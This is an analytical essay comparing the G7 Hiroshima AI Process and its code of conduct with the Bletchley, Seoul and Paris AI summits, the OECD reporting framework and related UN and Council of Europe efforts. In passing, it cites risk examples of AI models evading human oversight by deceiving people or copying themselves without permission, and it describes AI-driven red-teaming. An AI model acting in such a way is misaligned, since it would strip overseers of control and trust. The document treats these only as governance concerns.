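# The G7 Hiroshima AI Process and the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris AI summits: complements or competitors?

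## The Hiroshima AI Process, the AI summits and the parallel initiatives

The Hiroshima AI Process is the G7's joint work on advanced artificial intelligence. The G7's members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. Their leaders started the process in May 2023, when Japan held the group's rotating presidency. Its best-known product is the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, a voluntary code for organisations that build the most capable AI systems. In November 2023 Britain brought together a larger group of governments, including China's, at Bletchley Park to discuss the dangers of these systems. Further summits followed in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). Meanwhile, an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General wrote two reports on AI governance, and the Council of Europe, a human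 rights organisation separate from the EU, drew up a treaty.

Commentators disagree about how the G7's work relates to the AI summits. Some call the two complements, meaning that they did different jobs and the results fit together. One might write rules of conduct, for example, while the other studied the risks. Others call them competitors, because ministers have limited time, companies will answer only so many questionnaires, and it may be unclear whose norms count when two forums set them for the same developers. Still others call the G7 work a bridge. This is a stronger claim than complementarity, because a bridge has to connect initiatives that would otherwise stay separate, for instance by letting a company use what it does under one set of rules to satisfy another. These views are compatible. Two forums can divide the work sensibly and still need the same few officials, and their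 work can fit together without either forum connecting separate initiatives.

### The G7 track

The mandate takes up a few lines in paragraph 38 of the very long Hiroshima communiqué, which "The World and Japan" Database (2023) reproduces. The leaders told their ministers to set up a working group and, before the end of 2023, to discuss generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. The ministers were to cooperate with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a policy body of mostly high-income democracies, and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative that runs practical projects. The leaders suggested five topics: governance, intellectual property, transparency, foreign information manipulation and responsible use. They also stressed interoperability, the degree to which an organisation can reuse its work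 on one jurisdiction's rules to meet another's, while accepting that G7 members would choose different policies.

By September the G7 (2023) had a first result, a ministerial statement endorsing an OECD stocktake of the risks and opportunities of generative AI. On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit, the leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed a set of eleven guiding principles and the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, and called on developers to commit to the Code. They added that they looked forward to the British meeting. They also gave their ministers until the end of the year to complete a wider package, which the digital ministers of the G7 (2023) endorsed on 1 December as the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework. It has four parts:

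1. The OECD's report on generative AI, which served as background analysis for the negotiators.
2. Twelve guiding principles for everyone who designs, deploys, provides or uses advanced AI. Eleven are the October principles for developers, which the ministers extended to other actors wherever they can apply. The twelfth, new in December, concerns responsible use: people and organisations should improve digital literacy and share information about emerging risks.
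3. The Hiroshima Code of Conduct, which turns the eleven developer principles into more detailed actions.
4. Joint projects with the OECD, GPAI and UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, including a competition to test ways of countering disinformation.

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (the Code) is eight pages long. The G7 offered it as voluntary guidance while governments work out more detailed rules, and left each jurisdiction free to apply it in its own way. The Code loosely defines its subject as "the most advanced AI systems", including foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) and generative systems. *Shaping Global AI Governance*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, interprets the loose definition as a way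 of letting the text keep up with the technology. The report also sorts the Code's eleven actions into three groups.

Six of the actions concern risk management:

- Developers should test systems at several points in their life, above all before release, and use outside testers as well as their own staff.
- They should watch for vulnerabilities and misuse once a system is in use.
- They should publish their policies on governance and risk.
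- They should guard model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, against theft by outsiders and insiders.
- Where it is technically feasible, they should mark AI-generated content, for example with watermarks.
- They should take care over the quality of their data and protect personal information and intellectual property.

Two actions concern disclosure. Developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release, with the results of safety evaluations and of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. They should also share information about incidents and dangerous capabilities with other companies, governments and researchers. The remaining three actions are to research safety and societal risks, use AI against problems such as climate change and disease, and work on international technical standards.

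Most of the specific dangers appear under the first action. Developers should consider how AI could make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons easier to obtain, and how it could be used in cyberattacks. They should also consider the risks from systems that control physical equipment or interfere with critical infrastructure, and from models that copy themselves or train other models. The list also includes bias, privacy violations, disinformation and the possibility that one event sets off a chain reaction across a city or a whole field of activity. Elsewhere in the Code, the G7 told organisations not to develop or deploy systems in ways that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but set no threshold for "substantial".

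The timeline in *Hiroshima AI Process*, by the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), shows that later presidencies continued the process. In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, ministers asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how organisations apply the Code. The resulting reporting framework, a questionnaire that organisations answer publicly, opened on 7 February 2025. In May 2024, Japan launched the Friends Group for countries inside and outside the G7 that support the process. Under Canada's presidency in 2025, the leaders drew on the Hiroshima work for the part of their AI Adoption Roadmap on trust.

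### The summit track

Britain called its meeting at Bletchley Park the AI Safety Summit. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the summit aimed to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. On the first day, 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the EU agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024.

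The Bletchley Declaration states that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through deliberate misuse or because people fail to keep the models under control. It expresses particular concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. The signatories' agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop national policies suited to them, and they agreed to support an international network of research on frontier safety. They asked developers to be transparent about plans to measure and control harmful capabilities, but set no detailed rules. The declaration mentions cooperation on "common principles and codes of conduct" without naming the code that the G7 had published two days before.

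The second summit, which South Korea and Britain co-hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024, produced four texts with different signatories. Three of them are in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

Leaders of the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the EU agreed the Seoul Declaration on the first day. They named innovation and inclusivity alongside safety as linked goals and expressed support for putting the Hiroshima Code into operation.

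The same eleven signatories attached a Statement of Intent on the science of AI safety, in which they undertook to link AI safety institutes in a network. These government-backed bodies test advanced models and study their risks. Britain had launched the first at the time of the Bletchley summit, with £100 million of initial funding, and the United States, Japan and Singapore had followed, according to the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). Through the network, the institutes could exchange information about models, monitor harms and incidents, and build tests together.

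The Seoul Ministerial Statement came a day later and had wider backing, from 27 countries and the EU. Brazil, China and Ireland had joined the Bletchley Declaration but are not on the list, which does include Mexico and New Zealand. The ministers addressed frontier risk in more detail than the leaders had. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without mitigation, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Their examples were a model that gives real help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, and a model that evades human oversight by deceiving people or replicating itself without permission.

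Companies, not governments, made the pledges in the fourth text. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists the first 16. Nine are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others are Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), notes that more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025.

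There are eight voluntary commitments, and most of them turn on a published safety framework, which each company was to have ready by the Paris summit. In outline, a company has to do the following:

- assess the risks of a frontier model before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, taking advice from its home government where appropriate, and explain how it chose them;
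- describe the safeguards that will keep risks below the thresholds, and what it will do if a model reaches one;
- assign responsibility and resources inside the company, and tell the public how it is carrying out the commitments, except where disclosure would add to the risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit.

The company has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold. In its announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the UK government described these pledges as building on earlier ones, including the Hiroshima Code.

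France and India co-hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the closing statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025), but the United States and the United Kingdom did not (The Brussels Times, *Paris Summit*, 2025). The statement covers much more than frontier safety. The signatories wanted wider access to AI, less market concentration, better knowledge of AI's effects on jobs, and attention to its energy use. Founding members started a platform to support AI projects in the public interest, and the signatories welcomed an observatory on AI and energy with the International Energy Agency. In a single short paragraph on safety, they commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and took note of the voluntary commitments. They listed the Hiroshima AI Process among existing initiatives, alongside the work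 of the UN, the OECD, the Council of Europe and others.

India then hosted the fourth summit in the series, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026 (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *AI Diplomacy*).

### The United Nations and the Council of Europe

The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI was asked to analyse international AI governance and make non-binding recommendations. Its interim report of December 2023, *Governing AI for Humanity*, proposed guiding principles, such as inclusivity and the public interest, and listed functions that international institutions should perform. As CSIS summarises them, those functions include assessing where AI is heading, harmonising standards and risk management, and helping countries to develop and use AI for economic and social benefit. The final report, under the same title, appeared on 19 September 2024. According to Japan's Ministry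 of Foreign Affairs, the General Assembly adopted terms of reference by consensus on 26 August 2025 for two new bodies, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

The Council of Europe produced a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Parties must keep activities throughout the life of an AI system consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also provide legal remedies and a way to manage risks and impacts. Ministers opened the treaty for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Irish Tech News' *Council of Europe first ever global treaty on AI* lists ten signatories that day, including the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and Israel. Canada and Japan signed on 11 February 2025, the second day of the Paris summit. By then, the EU and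 every G7 country outside it had signed.

Signing the convention does not make a country a party to it. The convention enters into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and then on the first day of the month following a three-month wait (encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Armenia became the nineteenth signatory in January 2026 (Center for Eurasian Studies, 2026), and Albania signed on 15 June. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). In mid-June, the Dutch Treaty Database's entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still listed no date of entry into force for the EU, so the treaty did not yet bind even the EU at that point.

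| Initiative | Date | Members or signatories | Addressees | Legal force | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima AI Process | From May 2023 | G7 and EU | Mainly developers; some principles for all AI actors | Voluntary | Code of 11 actions, 12 principles, OECD report, joint projects |
| Bletchley Declaration | Nov 2023 | 28 countries and EU; New Zealand later | Mainly states | Political statement | Shared agenda on frontier risk |
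| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and EU | States | Political statement | Plan for a network of AI safety institutes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and EU | Mainly states | Political statement | Plan to identify thresholds for severe risk |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | 16 companies at first | Companies | Voluntary | Published safety frameworks |
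| Paris statement | Feb 2025 | 58 countries, EU and African Union Commission | Mainly states | Political statement | Public-interest AI platform, energy and jobs observatories |
| UN advisory body | Reports Dec 2023 and Sept 2024 | Advisers to the UN Secretary-General | Mainly states and the UN | Recommendations | *Governing AI for Humanity* |
| Council of Europe convention | Open since Sept 2024 | At least 20 signatories by June 2026 | States and the EU | Binding on parties once in force | Treaty |

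## Complementarity: whether the two tracks did different work

This section treats the G7 track and the summit track as complements if each supplies something the other lacks, or if one uses what the other has produced. By this standard they were complements, though less neatly than their hosts suggested. Their rules for companies overlap on most subjects. The summit track added thresholds for intolerable risk, and the G7 track added breadth and a system of regular public reports. In 2026, the OECD also began to build the summits' work into the G7's questionnaire.

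### The official claims

Britain offered the clearest division of labour. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the Bletchley meeting, said that the summit's focus should be "complementary and not duplicative" of existing efforts, among which it listed the Hiroshima AI Process. The summit would deal with misuse, such as help with a biological or cyber attack, and with loss of control over advanced systems. Existing international processes and national governments would handle misinformation, bias and mass automation.

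Other statements were vaguer. In the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), the G7 leaders said of the British summit only that they looked forward to it. *Prime Minister Kishida's Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, told the Seoul summit by video that the two efforts were complementary. His reason was that developers would be more likely to implement the Hiroshima Code if governments discussed AI safety in more depth. In paragraph 8 of the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), published by the UK government, the leaders at Seoul acknowledged the Friends Group and also mentioned the OECD's AI principles, a General Assembly resolution and the UN advisory body.

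None of this is strong evidence. Britain belonged to the G7 and was launching a new summit within days of the G7's Code, so it could hardly have called that summit a duplicate. Kishida was promoting a process his own government had started. Every G7 country signed the Seoul Declaration, along with the EU and only three others, so most of the leaders who praised the Hiroshima work at Seoul were praising their own governments' work.

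The British statement can at least be checked against the texts, but they do not support it. The Code's first action covers weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves, which are the misuse and control problems that Britain had assigned to the summit. The Bletchley signatories expressed particular concern about disinformation. The two tracks may have done different work, but they did not divide the risks between them.

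Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) made a fuller case for the summits' niche in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published shortly before the Paris summit. They argued that the summits filled gaps left by the broader work of the OECD, GPAI, the G7 and the UN, and that no other forum was dedicated to the most capable AI systems. They credited the summits with company pledges, national AI safety institutes and an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. To protect the niche, they proposed splitting future summits in two. A core group of countries and leading AI companies would discuss the governance of advanced AI, while a wider group discussed its uses in the public interest. They feared that a summit on AI in general would draw in many more technology companies and get caught up in arguments over matters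 such as social media.

The claim about the niche is too strong, because the G7 also wrote its Code for the most advanced systems. It is a better fit for what the summits produced, since the G7's 2023 package contains no testing institutes and no standing scientific assessment of frontier risk. But Velasco and colleagues were close to the summits. They drew on a workshop with organisers of earlier summits, and one co-author, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired the scientific report.

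### The Code and the Seoul commitments compared

The best test of complementarity is what each track asked of the same companies. *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation*, a 2024 Brookings analysis, briefly compares the two. It judged the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at Seoul, less specific than the Hiroshima Code (which it calls an OECD code, although the G7 wrote it). The Code covers red-teaming, watermarking and fairly detailed transparency reports. But Brookings found that only the Seoul commitments included a promise to set thresholds for intolerable risk.

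Brookings was right about thresholds, but its other contrast needs qualifying. In a paragraph above the eight numbered commitments in AGORA's copy of the Seoul text, the companies also affirm a list of current best practices, including internal and external red-teaming, protection of model weights, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, and ways for users to recognise AI-generated audio and images. The companies also undertook to report publicly on their models' "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", which is almost word for word the Code's third action. The two texts are probably similar because both drew on similar pledges that the White House had obtained from American companies in 2023.

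| Subject | Hiroshima Code | Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Internal and independent external testing | Internal and external, for severe and novel threats |
| Threshold for intolerable risk | None; systems should not pose "unreasonable risks" | Required, with an explanation and examples |
| When to stop | General rule against seriously harmful systems | No development or deployment if safeguards cannot keep risk below the threshold |
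| Public reports on models | One for each significant release, with evaluation and red-team results | A single clause, with no list of contents |
| Marking AI content | Any content, where feasible, and tools for checking it | Audio and visual content |
| Security of model weights | Yes | Yes |
| Data quality, privacy and intellectual property | Yes | No |
| Human rights and democratic values | Yes | No |
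| Named companies and a deadline | None | 16 companies at first; frameworks due by the Paris summit |

The rows on thresholds and stopping matter most. A Seoul signatory has to say in advance how much risk is too much and monitor how close its models come to that point. A company that follows the Code has to look for many of the same dangers and reduce them, but does not have to set such a limit. Each Seoul signatory sets its own threshold, however, so two companies can keep the same pledge with very different limits. Brookings was therefore optimistic in thinking the pledge could lead to a globally harmonised approach.

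The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published on 27 October, three days before the G7's Code, already included thresholds. It describes nine safety processes, and eight have a counterpart in the Code, such as model evaluations, security and research on risks. The two texts match least closely on training data, where Britain wanted developers to remove material that could give a model dangerous capabilities, while the G7 was concerned with bias, privacy and copyright.

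The process with no counterpart is "responsible capability scaling", in which a developer strengthens its safeguards as its models become more capable. Britain suggested defining thresholds by specific, testable observations, so that people with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. Developers could set lower warning levels to avoid overshooting a threshold, commit to safeguards in advance, tell governments when a model reached a threshold, and prepare to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Britain presented these as options rather than policy, and intended them to "build on and complement" work in the G7 and elsewhere.

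So at least one G7 government knew of the idea when the G7 published a code without it. The idea was not Britain's own, since the AI company Anthropic had published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to capability thresholds, in September 2023. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023), also sent as a letter dated 5 October, has responsible capability scaling as the first of its nine headings. The summit track's own addition came at Seoul, where 16 companies turned a practice of some frontier developers into a public pledge with a deadline.

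### How the reporting framework works

The G7 had promised in the Code to develop ways of monitoring it, and the reporting framework was the result. A G7 working group oversaw a draft questionnaire, which the OECD tested between 9 July and 6 September 2024. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), 20 organisations from 10 countries took part, including AI developers, start-ups, universities and auditing firms. The OECD presented the results to the G7 on 18 September. The next step was to map other reporting frameworks so that companies would not have to answer the same questions twice.

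*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, Brookings, 2026) places the framework's launch at the Paris summit, but the launch came three days before the summit opened. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes the framework as a direct outcome of the G7 process. The timing may have helped with publicity, but it does not make the framework a product of the summit.

The first version of the OECD's reporting questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections, from risk evaluation to AI's social benefits. Organisations answered in their own words and at any length. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* gives 15 April 2025 as the deadline for joining the first round. Organisations could file at any time after that.

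The OECD publishes every report in full but does not verify the substance. Under the rules in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check only that an organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. Organisations must report at least once a year, and those that do appear on an official list, which is neither an endorsement nor a certificate. The OECD may remove an organisation that misses a year or acts inconsistently with its own report.

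These checks are weak, but they are the G7 track's clearest addition to the summits' work, because the Seoul commitments have no equivalent. Each Seoul signatory publishes its own document in its own format, and the text doesn't make anyone responsible for collecting the documents or asking for a new one every year.

### One developer and two deadlines

Microsoft signed the Seoul commitments and also reported to the OECD, so comparing its two documents shows how much extra disclosure the OECD report produced. It had to publish the safety framework promised at Seoul, which it calls the Frontier Governance Framework, for the Paris summit, and answer the OECD's 39 questions by the April deadline. It answered them in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). The last column of the table compares those answers with what the Paris framework had to contain.

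| Subject | What Microsoft told the OECD | Repeated or new |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | It tracks help with weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy | Repeated |
| Rule for stopping | It will pause development and deployment if it cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk | Repeated |
| Outside evaluators | Qualified experts help to test for the tracked capabilities | Repeated |
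| Everyday uses of AI | It restricts some uses and reviews sensitive ones, such as those affecting life opportunities | New |
| Testing for everyday harms | Automated tests cover hateful or sexual content, election information and copied material | New |
| Marking AI content | Images from Bing Image Creator carry provenance data | New |

The new material includes some substantive detail. In Microsoft's automated tests, one AI model plays a hostile user and probes the system being tested. Another model grades the exchanges using instructions from human experts, and staff compare its grades with those given by people. Microsoft also admitted that many standard benchmarks translate poorly to real-world use. But this material is new only in the sense that it fell outside the scope of the Paris framework. Microsoft had released one of the report's red-teaming tools in February 2024. The company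 itself noted "significant overlap" among the various frameworks' expectations on risk assessment, incident reporting and governance.

Anthropic added much less. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), 36 of the 39 answers refer readers to the company's Transparency Hub, a website about its safety practices, and most of those contain nothing else. The other three are a bare "yes" on incident reports and short answers about staff training and telling users they are dealing with an AI.

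In the July 2026 version of the hub, Anthropic labels each practice with the voluntary commitments it serves. Its safety policies, risk assessments, information sharing and public reports carry the labels of both the Code and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The entry on identifying risks, which describes its capability thresholds, has only the Seoul label. Privacy, intellectual property and technical standards count towards the Code but not towards the Seoul commitments. This is close to the pattern in the texts. For a large frontier developer, then, the two tracks shared a common core of commitments and each added some of its own. A company that already published its practices online could satisfy the OECD mostly with links.

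### The first reports

The framework added more where companies had made no promises at Seoul. The OECD lists 25 reports from the first round, which ran through December 2025. Only five came from the 16 original Seoul signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most of the others came from organisations not competing to build frontier AI, including Japanese telecoms companies, small consultancies and a school in South Korea.

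In *How are AI developers managing risks?*, Perset and Fialho Esposito (2025) analysed the first 20 reports for the OECD and found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated risk evaluations, including adversarial testing and AI-assisted tools. In its summary of the results, the OECD (2025) said that larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices, especially in assessing risks to society as a whole. Use of watermarks and other tools for tracing AI content remained limited beyond some large firms. This weakens one of the contrasts Brookings drew, because the Code's fuller text on watermarking had not yet led to wide use.

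The reports are also hard to compare. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, a comment for the regulatory news service MLex, attributed their wide variation partly to the questionnaire's loose structure. Bogen and colleagues read 24 reports, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Most answers were general, with few figures such as error rates, and often did not distinguish existing practices from planned ones. Some of the companies under the closest public scrutiny gave the least detail in their reports and relied on links to their own material, which they can change at any time.

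The G7 track supplied something the summits lacked, but its quality was modest. The framework put a range of organisations on record in one place, but it did not yet let a reader judge whether one developer was safer than another.

### Version 2.0 and the use of summit work

The OECD launched a new version in Paris on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers. According to the OECD (2026), it is simpler for small firms, covers AI agents, and separates companies that build models from those that build applications or put AI systems to use. More than 50 organisations had already pledged to complete it.

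The change to question 1A matters most for complementarity. In the OECD's first questionnaire, the *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, organisations had to explain how they define or classify risks, "such as unreasonable risks", but did not have to mention thresholds. In the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, they must explain how they define the thresholds at which severe risks would count as unreasonable, and a footnote cites the Seoul commitments as a model. The new form also draws on other summit work. It has a question on whether any institute in the network of AI safety institutes takes part in an organisation's testing. It also has a box for tests in several languages and cultures, which the OECD took from a company commitment made at the New Delhi summit.

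This is the best evidence that one track used the other's output, but it has limits. An organisation without formal thresholds may describe its other decision criteria instead, so the question asks only for disclosure, whereas the Seoul companies made a promise. The borrowing also makes the tracks more alike, because a Seoul signatory now has to explain its thresholds in both, although it can presumably give the same answer.

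Less has moved from the G7 process to the summits, apart from the supportive words for the Code at Seoul. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* records that the OECD, a Japanese ministry, Infosys and Microsoft held a session on the reporting framework at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The session gave the G7's work an audience, but it does not show that the summit used that work.

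The pledges for version 2.0 were a poor guide to who would report. Anthropic was not on the May list of pledges. Google's name is also missing from the list's text, though there is a gap where it would fall alphabetically. By the end of November 2026, the OECD had published 35 new reports, including ones from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere. Another report, from an American company, is listed without a name. It is probably Google's, because the entry for Google's 2025 report also lacks a name. Amazon and Mistral AI had pledged in May, but the OECD had listed no new report from either. If the unnamed report is Google's, five of the 16 original Seoul signatories have reported under the new version. Meta, xAI, IBM and Samsung, which all signed at Seoul, have not appeared in either round.

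## Competition: whether the two tracks drew on the same attention, members and authority

Two forums compete when one gains leaders' time, participants or authority at the other's expense. For example, a prime minister might skip a summit because the G7 had already dealt with AI, or a company might answer the OECD's questionnaire and then decline to publish a safety framework. There is little evidence of this between 2023 and 2025. The Hiroshima Code and the Seoul commitments cover many of the same dangers, and Microsoft repeated much of its material for both, but neither track lost anything from this overlap. The two tracks did share their most powerful members, however, and both moved away from safety when American policy changed in 2025.

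### Regime complexes and forum shopping

Political scientists use the term regime complex for a set of overlapping institutions that govern the same broad issue with no hierarchy among them. In *Global AI governance*, Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) describe the institutions dealing with AI as a weak regime complex. Some are linked, as when the G7 drew on OECD and GPAI work for the Hiroshima AI Process, but most work separately.

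This arrangement allows forum shopping, in which a state or company picks the institution most likely to give it the result it wants. Roberts and colleagues give the example of technical standards for AI, which at least four international bodies write, so a company can choose among them. The G7 and summit tracks gave companies less reason to shop because both sets of rules were voluntary and a company could ignore them all. It is hard to argue that the Seoul signatories that never reported to the OECD, such as Meta, were looking for the softer rules, because only the Seoul text requires a threshold for intolerable risk.

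A single central body would remove the choice. Roberts and colleagues considered one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets standards for nuclear technology, monitors compliance and controls access to materials. It could reduce friction between institutions, and if the UN's members created it, it would have a mandate that no small club has. But the paper rejects the idea as unworkable. A fixed mandate could soon become outdated, the body would need unprecedented access to private companies' work, and those companies would have strong reasons to try to capture it. The paper also argues that AI lacks the physical bottlenecks of nuclear technology. That argument is weaker, because the United States already restricts exports of the advanced chips on which AI depends.

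Roberts and colleagues preferred to keep several forums and coordinate them better, because governments can then make progress in one forum while another is stuck, and adapt more easily as the technology changes. They cited climate policy as a precedent. After the Copenhagen conference failed in 2009, governments and companies acted at many levels, informed by a common scientific panel. They acknowledged that members of a loose system can dodge responsibility or break promises, and that poorly funded groups cannot attend every meeting. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* also argues for several centres, so that others remain if one fails.

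### Were there too many forums?

As soon as Britain announced its summit in June 2023, critics complained that it was adding another process to an already crowded field. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) reports this criticism and responds that the summit would have a distinct focus on frontier risks, although it would need to coordinate with other efforts, especially GPAI. This response is only partly convincing, because the G7 included many of the same risks in its Code four days later. But the summit also brought in governments that the G7 had left out.

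In *Navigating the Global AI Governance Landscape* (2023), Global Partners Digital, an organisation that works on human rights and digital policy, counted more than 50 active international initiatives, nearly a quarter of them within the UN system. It warned that groups with little time and money had to choose where to take part, and expected some initiatives to merge as resources ran short.

However, the fifty initiatives counted include a treaty, voluntary codes, research observatories and events, and many of these feed into one another, so the total does not show how many compete. There is better evidence that having so many forums burdens participants. Global Partners Digital found that most initiatives gave outside groups few real opportunities to take part. Britain invited only a handful of civil society organisations to Bletchley, and critics objected to the short time that the EU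 and the United States allowed for comments on the G7's principles. A small organisation could easily miss its chance to contribute to both. This is a drawback of having many forums, but it does not mean that either track gained at the other's expense.

In *The AI Governance Arms Race*, published by the think tank Carnegie Europe, Csernatoni (2024) criticized "AI summit pageantry", in which leaders hold prominent meetings and produce mostly symbolic declarations and voluntary promises. She argued that having so many non-binding rules lets companies pick the ones they like. She conceded that summits could be a catalyst, and wanted each institution to find a niche and coordinate formally with the others.

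Her complaint about voluntary promises applies equally to the Hiroshima Code, so it gives no reason to prefer the G7. It also understates the Seoul commitments. No court could enforce them, but they had a deadline and were more than symbolic.

### October 2023: upstaging or coordination?

On 30 October 2023, the day the G7 released its Code, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. Among other things, it required companies to notify the US government when they trained models that posed a serious risk to national security, and to share their safety test results. The Bletchley summit opened two days later.

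Some observers concluded that the United States had upstaged Britain at the Bletchley summit. GZERO Media (2023) wrote that Biden, who did not attend, had drawn some attention away from the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. On the summit's first day, the United States announced an AI safety institute, less than a week after Sunak had promised the world's first. Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech on American policy away from the conference, partly to get more press attention. In Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023), Anand Menon, who runs the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, said the United States had "definitely cut across the summit".

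Officials gave Bloomberg a different account. A British official said that the Americans had told Britain about their institute months earlier and that the announcement was planned to coincide with the summit. An American official said that the two governments had worked very closely on the event and the policy announcements. Both officials had an interest in denying a quarrel, but two White House documents from that week are consistent with their account. *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes the order as supporting and complementing both the Hiroshima AI Process and the British summit. *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) describes plans for the new American institute to share information and collaborate on research with Britain's.

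Both readings can be right, because Washington could agree the dates with London and still take much of the attention. But the friction Bloomberg described was a contest for national leadership between two governments that belonged to both tracks. It concerned an American order and an American institute, not the G7 Code.

The summit may even have helped bring about the Code. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, credited Bletchley with spurring the G7, the White House and others to act. He was then president of the Carnegie Endowment, which had advised Britain on the summit. This gave the summit too much credit, because the G7 had begun its process in May, before Britain announced the meeting. The summit could still have affected the timing. Global Partners Digital noted that the G7 published its principles only three working days after the last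 deadline for comments. The G7 may have rushed to finish before Bletchley, though this is a guess.

Once the summit began, Japan used it to promote the G7's work. The Japan Times reports that Fumio Kishida, who joined by video, referred to the G7 statement and the wider policy framework that was to follow.

Leaders' time was scarce, but the Hiroshima AI Process can hardly have used up the time of the G7 leaders who stayed away from the Bletchley summit. Bloomberg's *Sunak’s AI Guest List Risks Falling Short as Leaders Hold Back* (2023) reported on 21 October that Biden, Germany's Olaf Scholz and Canada's Justin Trudeau would not attend. Italy's Giorgia Meloni was the only G7 leader besides Sunak to come in person. According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers’ Meeting* (2023), the ministers' meeting that September was a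 one-hour video conference, and the leaders welcomed the Code in a short written statement.

### China's place

The two tracks differed most clearly over China, which is not a G7 member and took no part in the Hiroshima AI Process. In September 2023 the legal scholar Bradford (2023) wrote that Britain's biggest decision about the Bletchley summit was whether to invite China or hold a more exclusive meeting for the G7 and other democracies. Britain invited China. Garfinkel and Heim had argued in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* that the summit might be a "fleeting opportunity" to bring China into global AI governance.

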